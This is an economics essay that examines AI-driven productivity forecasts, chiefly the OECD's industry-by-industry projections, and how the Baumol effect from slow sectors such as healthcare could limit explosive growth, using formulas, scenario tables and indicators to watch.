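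Jones and Tonetti's historical data are also a poor guide to healthcare, because the official figures for private business exclude government and non-profit organisations, which run public schools and many American hospitals. Past automation in the whole economy may therefore have been slower than they estimate. Their assumption that firms automate labour-intensive tasks first also looks doubtful in hospitals, where software is taking over notes and billing but not labour-intensive, hands-on nursing.

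Korinek and colleagues count doctors and registered nurses as cognitive workers, and put nursing assistants and home health aides in the other group, which AI does not affect. In their model, registered nurses are therefore as exposed to AI as accountants, even though much of their job is physical work such as washing and lifting patients and giving injections.

That choice probably makes little difference to GDP in 2030. Doctors, registered nurses and similar staff make up about 6% of American employment. If AI could do none of their work, the cognitive work it could do would fall from 62% to about 56% of the total, still above the 50% that the extreme scenario requires. But to reach 50%, AI would have to affect nearly 90% of the remaining cognitive work, instead of 80% of the original amount.

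## Reading industry-by-industry models, and building one that could decide the question

Filippucci, Gal and Schief at the OECD have built a model in which households choose between the products of dozens of industries, which also sell to each other. *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over ten years. Their forecasts are far below the 15% growth in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

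### How the OECD economists project AI's gains

They start with each industry separately and multiply three numbers:

industry's ten-year productivity gain = gain per exposed task × share of tasks exposed × share of firms using AI

The gain per task comes from studies of people working with and without AI. Filippucci and colleagues (2026) list seven in their appendix, covering work such as customer service, business writing and coding. The average gain is 37%, or 31% without the coding studies, and they use 30%. That is cautious, partly because the average mixes time saved with extra output. Someone who writes a document in 40% less time can write 67% more documents a day, but the average counts this as a 40% gain. When they convert every result into extra output, the average rises to 57%.

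A task counts as exposed if a language model could make it much faster. In finance, software and professional services, 50% to 80% of tasks are exposed, compared with about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. The 2024 study's two alternative assumptions about adoption, that 23% or 40% of firms will use AI in their main business after ten years, are based on how electricity, computers and the internet spread.

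An industry with 60% of its tasks exposed and 40% of its firms using AI would gain 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 7.2%, in ten years, which is about 0.7% a year. Depending on the assumptions, projected ten-year gains range from 1–2% in farming, fishing and mining to 15–20% in industries that do mostly knowledge work.

The model then combines the industries. Each one uses its own labour and capital and supplies from other industries, so cheaper engineering also lowers the cost of cars. Three elasticities describe how easily firms replace their own workers and machines with bought-in supplies, how easily they replace one supply with another, and how easily households switch between final products. The total gain is the direct gain in each industry, plus the gains suppliers pass on, minus any Baumol effect.

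The first step adapts a calculation by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He assumed that AI could help with about 20% of work, that using it would be profitable in 23% of those cases within ten years, and that it would save 27% of labour costs in those cases. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of such work, so the total saving over the decade is 0.2 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or 0.7%. Filippucci and colleagues get a larger figure partly because they count savings on capital as well as labour, since a programmer who finishes early also frees a computer and a desk. They also add the gains that pass through suppliers.

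Kuusi (2025), in *GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers*, used assumptions similar to Acemoglu's in a model of Finland and got 0.14 points of growth a year, twice Acemoglu's 0.07. With wider adoption he got 0.44. Supplier links and investment each explain part of the difference. In his model, each 1% rise in TFP eventually raises labour productivity by 1.75% to 1.94%, because firms respond by buying more machines. Filippucci and colleagues assume 1.5%, which turns their 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth into 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth.

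### How much the Baumol effect takes away

The 2024 study has three main scenarios and two more extreme ones.

| Scenario | Firms using AI after ten years | Where productivity rises | Demand and movement | Baumol effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low adoption | 23% | Mostly knowledge work | σ near one, free movement | Small |
| High adoption, better software | 40% | More tasks in most industries | σ near one, free movement | Small |
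| Uneven adoption | 40% on average | Fastest in knowledge industries | Very low σ, no movement | Larger |
| Concentrated boom | 40% | 100% in the few most exposed industries, 14% elsewhere | Very low σ, no movement | Cuts the gain by a third |
| AI with robots | 40% | Knowledge work and manual work | Very low σ, no movement | None |

The figure of a third comes from the economists' own summary, *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024). It is a large loss for a scenario where productivity only doubles in the most exposed industries.

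The uneven scenario changes adoption, demand and the movement of workers together, so comparing it with the scenario above it does not show which change matters most. The robot scenario is more informative because demand is just as inelastic and workers are just as immobile, yet there is no Baumol effect, since productivity rises at similar rates in every industry. Inelastic demand and immobile workers hold back growth only when productivity rises faster in some industries than in others.

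Later versions have higher forecasts. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, a 2025 review by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, puts the American gain at 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points of TFP growth a year. The 2026 paper divides the United States into 65 industries and raises the top of the range to 0.9.

*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) extends the team's method to the other G7 countries. It projects that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain. The top figure assumes that firms take up AI as fast as people took up mobile phones. The projected gains for Italy and Japan are only 0.2 to 0.8 points, because their firms adopt AI more slowly and the five most exposed industries make up about 15% of their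 economies, compared with about a quarter of the American one. In a policy brief on these results, Filippucci and colleagues describe the projections as the product of task gains, exposure and adoption. They give no separate figure for the Baumol effect, but warn that obstacles to moving workers and capital could reduce the gains.

None of this work gives a separate growth result for healthcare. In slides from May 2025, Filippucci and colleagues rank 43 industries by exposure to generative AI, and health and social care comes tenth, above nearly all of manufacturing. The slow industries in their model are farming, mining and construction. The ranking makes sense for software that helps people with notes, letters and records. It is much less useful for judging AI that replaces people, because a nurse who writes notes faster still has to wash and lift patients.

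### Why small gains hide the effect

The OECD forecasts cannot settle the argument about explosive growth, because their method does not allow for it. In these forecasts, people remain involved in every task and work somewhat faster, so no part of the economy's output becomes abundant. Even if every task were exposed to AI and every firm used it, each industry's productivity would rise 30% in ten years, or 2.7% a year, before counting gains from its suppliers.

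The Baumol effect is also bound to be small when the gains are small. Suppose productivity rises g-fold outside the slow sector and workers can move. For moderate gains, the fraction of output lost to shifting shares is roughly

½ × (1 − σ) × f × (1 − f) × (ln g)²

where ln g is the natural logarithm of g. The gain itself rises in proportion to ln g, but the loss rises with its square. Doubling ln g doubles the gain and quadruples the loss.

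The table shows exact results for a σ of 0.5 and a non-automated share of 0.45, which is in the middle of the earlier range for all the slow sectors combined. The last two columns show how much of the gain disappears because spending shifts towards the slow sectors.

| Productivity elsewhere | Output if shares did not shift | Output, workers move | Output, workers stay | Gain lost, workers move | Gain lost, workers stay |
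|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10% | 1.054 | 1.053 | 1.053 | 1% | 2% |
| 2 times | 1.46 | 1.42 | 1.38 | 9% | 18% |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 38% | 62% |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 75% | 90% |

The Baumol effect is small enough to reasonably ignore in the first row, but in the last row it removes three-quarters of the gain, even though the economy and its consumers are the same. So a finding that the effect is small over the next decade of ordinary AI adoption doesn't rule out a very large effect under near-total automation.

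### The largest slow share that allows 10% growth

How big could the slow sectors be without ruling out 10% growth for fifteen years? Output would have to rise by a factor of 1.1^15, or 4.18. The most favourable case is one in which AI makes everything else unlimited. Setting the two ceilings equal to 4.18 and solving for f gives

Largest f if inputs can move = 4.18^(−(1 − σ))

Largest f if inputs stay in place = 4.18^(−(1 − σ)/σ)

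When σ is 0.5, the slow share can be at most 0.49 with free movement and 0.24 without it. When σ is 0.3, the limits are 0.37 and 0.04.

Real workers are somewhere in between. Suppose training places and licensing limit the slow sectors' workforce and capital to m times their present size in fifteen years. The ceiling is then m × f^(−σ/(1−σ)), as long as the rest of the economy has enough workers to supply that growth. Labour input in American health care and social assistance recently grew 2.5% a year, which would make m 1.45. The table shows the largest slow share at that pace and at twice that pace.

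| σ | Inputs stay | Slow sectors' inputs grow up to 2.5% a year | Up to 5% a year | Free movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Healthcare alone, at 0.11 to 0.18, is small enough in every column when σ is 0.5 or more. When σ is 0.3, healthcare rules out 10% growth if its workforce cannot grow faster than it does now, but not if recruitment doubles. Training capacity could therefore matter as much as anything AI does inside hospitals.

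The slow sectors combined, at 0.40 to 0.50, are a much more serious obstacle. At a σ of 0.3, they are too big however freely workers move. At a σ of 0.5, they are close to the limit even if workers move freely, and well above it at the recent pace of recruitment. They stop mattering only at a σ near 0.85.

A slow-sector share below the limit can still hold back growth, because productivity in the other sectors can't rise infinitely fast. With σ at 0.5 and free movement, productivity outside the slow sectors would have to grow 14% a year for fifteen years if f is 0.18, 19% if f is 0.30, 29% if f is 0.40, and 42% if f is 0.45. If f is 0.50, no rate is high enough. I would treat a share of 0.40 as a practical barrier, since nobody has seen productivity grow at anything like 29% a year across most of an economy.

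### What a decisive model would need

Those limits treat the slow part of the economy as one block with one elasticity. To settle the question, a model would have to describe each sector separately and have several features that no published model combines.

A model that could decide the question would begin with each sector's share of spending and the part of its work that AI cannot do without a person. Exposure ratings are the wrong measure of that part because they show where AI makes people faster. Counting every exposed task as automated would make f too small, and counting all of education or government as resistant would make it too large. Near the limit, small errors in f matter a great deal. Raising f from 0.40 to 0.45 raises the productivity growth needed elsewhere from 29% to 42%.

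The model also needs a date for when each resistant task could be automated. If robots take over a third of the slow sectors' work within the fifteen years, and do it as productively as machines elsewhere, the share falls from 0.45 to 0.30 and the required growth rate falls from 42% to 19%. A fixed list of resistant tasks would miss this, but assuming instant adoption would be just as misleading. A study of American factories in the American Economic Association's 2026 conference session *AI and Productivity* found that firms adopting industrial AI lost productivity at first, and that older businesses lost the most.

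The demand side of the model needs a separate σ for each sector, since restaurant meals are much easier to replace than surgery. It also needs income effects. If spending on slow services rises 1.2% for each 1% rise in income, a 4.2-fold rise in income takes their share of spending from 45% to about 60%, even when σ is one. Leaving out income effects would make fast growth look easier to sustain than it is.

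Supplier links matter because fast industries depend on slow work. If electricians account for 5% of a car's cost and nothing can replace them, the car can become at most 20 times cheaper relative to an electrician's time, however good the assembly robots are. A model that includes only final products could show car production growing without limit. It would also leave out temporary shortages of inputs such as power and memory chips.

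Existing models treat worker movement more crudely than any other part of the economy they represent. The OECD scenarios allow either free movement or none. A better model would track how many people can enter each occupation in a year, given the length of training, the number of training places and the licensing rules. Licensing should be a separate setting, so that users can see how changing the law would affect growth.

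Finally, the model needs to include investment, which the limits above leave out. Without it, the model would be biased towards slow growth. If new buildings and equipment raised the total stock of workers and machines by half over fifteen years, the largest slow share at a σ of 0.5 with free movement would rise from 0.49 to 0.60. Investment could also rise as services expand. León-Ledesma and Moro found in *The Rise of Services and Balanced Growth in Theory and Data* that the shift from goods to services is accompanied by a higher real investment rate and faster technical progress in making investment goods.

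Kuusi's results suggest how much these choices can matter. When he added a one-point rise in the share of automated tasks to modest AI gains, Finnish growth in his model reached 3.1% a year, compared with 1.8% in his benchmark. He cautions that there is little evidence so far for such permanent shifts.

### Testing the model on the past

A model should reproduce history before anyone trusts its forecasts. One test would start it with the American economy of 1948, feed in each industry's actual productivity growth, and compare the resulting prices, quantities and spending shares with the real ones. The model should also reproduce how much shifting shares reduced TFP growth, which was 0.24 percentage points a year.

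Computer manufacturing is a harder test because it is the closest recorded case of an industry's output becoming abundant. Between 1995 and 2007, TFP in American computer and electronics manufacturing rose about 800%, while the industry's value-added share fell only from 2.2% to 1.7%, according to slides by Filippucci and colleagues. If productivity elsewhere rose 10% and workers could move between industries, the share would have fallen to about 0.5% with a σ of 0.3. The actual fall implies a σ of nearly 0.9. New uses probably explain part of the difference, as they do for computers' share of income, and trade also contributed. A model with no new products would fail this test unless it used a σ that was too high for everything else.

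A model fitted to American data could be tested on European data. Duernecker expects the growth of stagnant services to keep reducing productivity growth in Europe, but expects the effect to fade quickly in the United States. The model should be able to explain this difference from the mix of services alone.

Even if a model passed all three tests, the historical evidence would still fall far short of the AI scenario. Computer manufacturing was about 2% of the economy, and no country has seen productivity rise ninefold in half of its industries at once.

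### Signs to watch

William Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether growth is about to accelerate without limit, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows:

1. Machines substitute easily for labour, with an elasticity above one.
2. Productivity growth is rising.
3. Capital's share of income is rising.
4. Capital is growing faster than output, and the gap is widening.
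5. Information capital, such as computers and software, is a rising share of all capital.
6. Official statistics are missing a growing amount of productivity growth.

The Lab scores each indicator by fixed rules and cautions that signs of takeoff would not prove that explosive growth is coming. The third test is the most useful for the argument about slow sectors, because capital's share should keep rising if machines take over nearly all work, while labour's share should eventually recover if spending shifts to services that still need people.

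Evidence on the second test is weak. American productivity growth has risen from about 1.5% to 2.2% a year, but the economist Chad Syverson, writing for EIG (2026), notes that the acceleration began when AI investment was still small. He adds that AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that one measure of TFP, which removes the effect of working people and equipment harder, grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

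The fifth test looks more positive. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that American spending on AI computing grew more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew more than 2,000% a year. Those figures imply that the price of a given amount of AI fell nearly 90% a year. With a σ below one and no new uses, spending would have fallen too. So far, people have found new uses for AI fast enough to more than offset its falling price.

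None of Nordhaus's tests measures slow sectors directly. Healthcare's relative price, share of spending and workforce are more informative about them, especially together. The table shows what should happen to healthcare, compared with everything else, if productivity elsewhere doubles relative to productivity in healthcare.

| | Relative price | Relative spending | Relative workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
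| Workers move, σ = 0.85 | 2 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| Workers move, σ = 0.5 | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Workers move, σ = 0.3 | 2 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Workers stay, σ = 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | No change |
| Workers stay, σ = 0.3 | 10 times | 5 times | No change |

If healthcare's relative price rises much faster than the productivity gap, workers are having trouble entering the sector. Nurses' pay would then also rise faster than pay for similar work elsewhere. If the price rises in line with the gap, the change in spending, adjusted for rising incomes, shows how easily customers substitute other goods and services for healthcare. Data on spending and jobs are probably more reliable than the official price index, which misses much of the improvement in treatment.

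The size of the changes matters as well as their direction, because official projections already show American health spending rising by about a quarter of a percentage point of GDP a year until 2034. In the main growth example, healthcare's share rises by about 1.3 points in the first year. A rise that large, together with rapid growth in the rest of the economy, would be strong evidence that the Baumol effect had become significant.

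Job growth in healthcare is harder to interpret. Haver Analytics cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that healthcare and social assistance will provide most of America's new jobs over the next decade, but an ageing population would produce much of that growth even without AI. Stronger evidence would be people leaving jobs that AI had taken over and qualifying as nurses, carers and technicians, at a pace well above the recent 2.5% a year.
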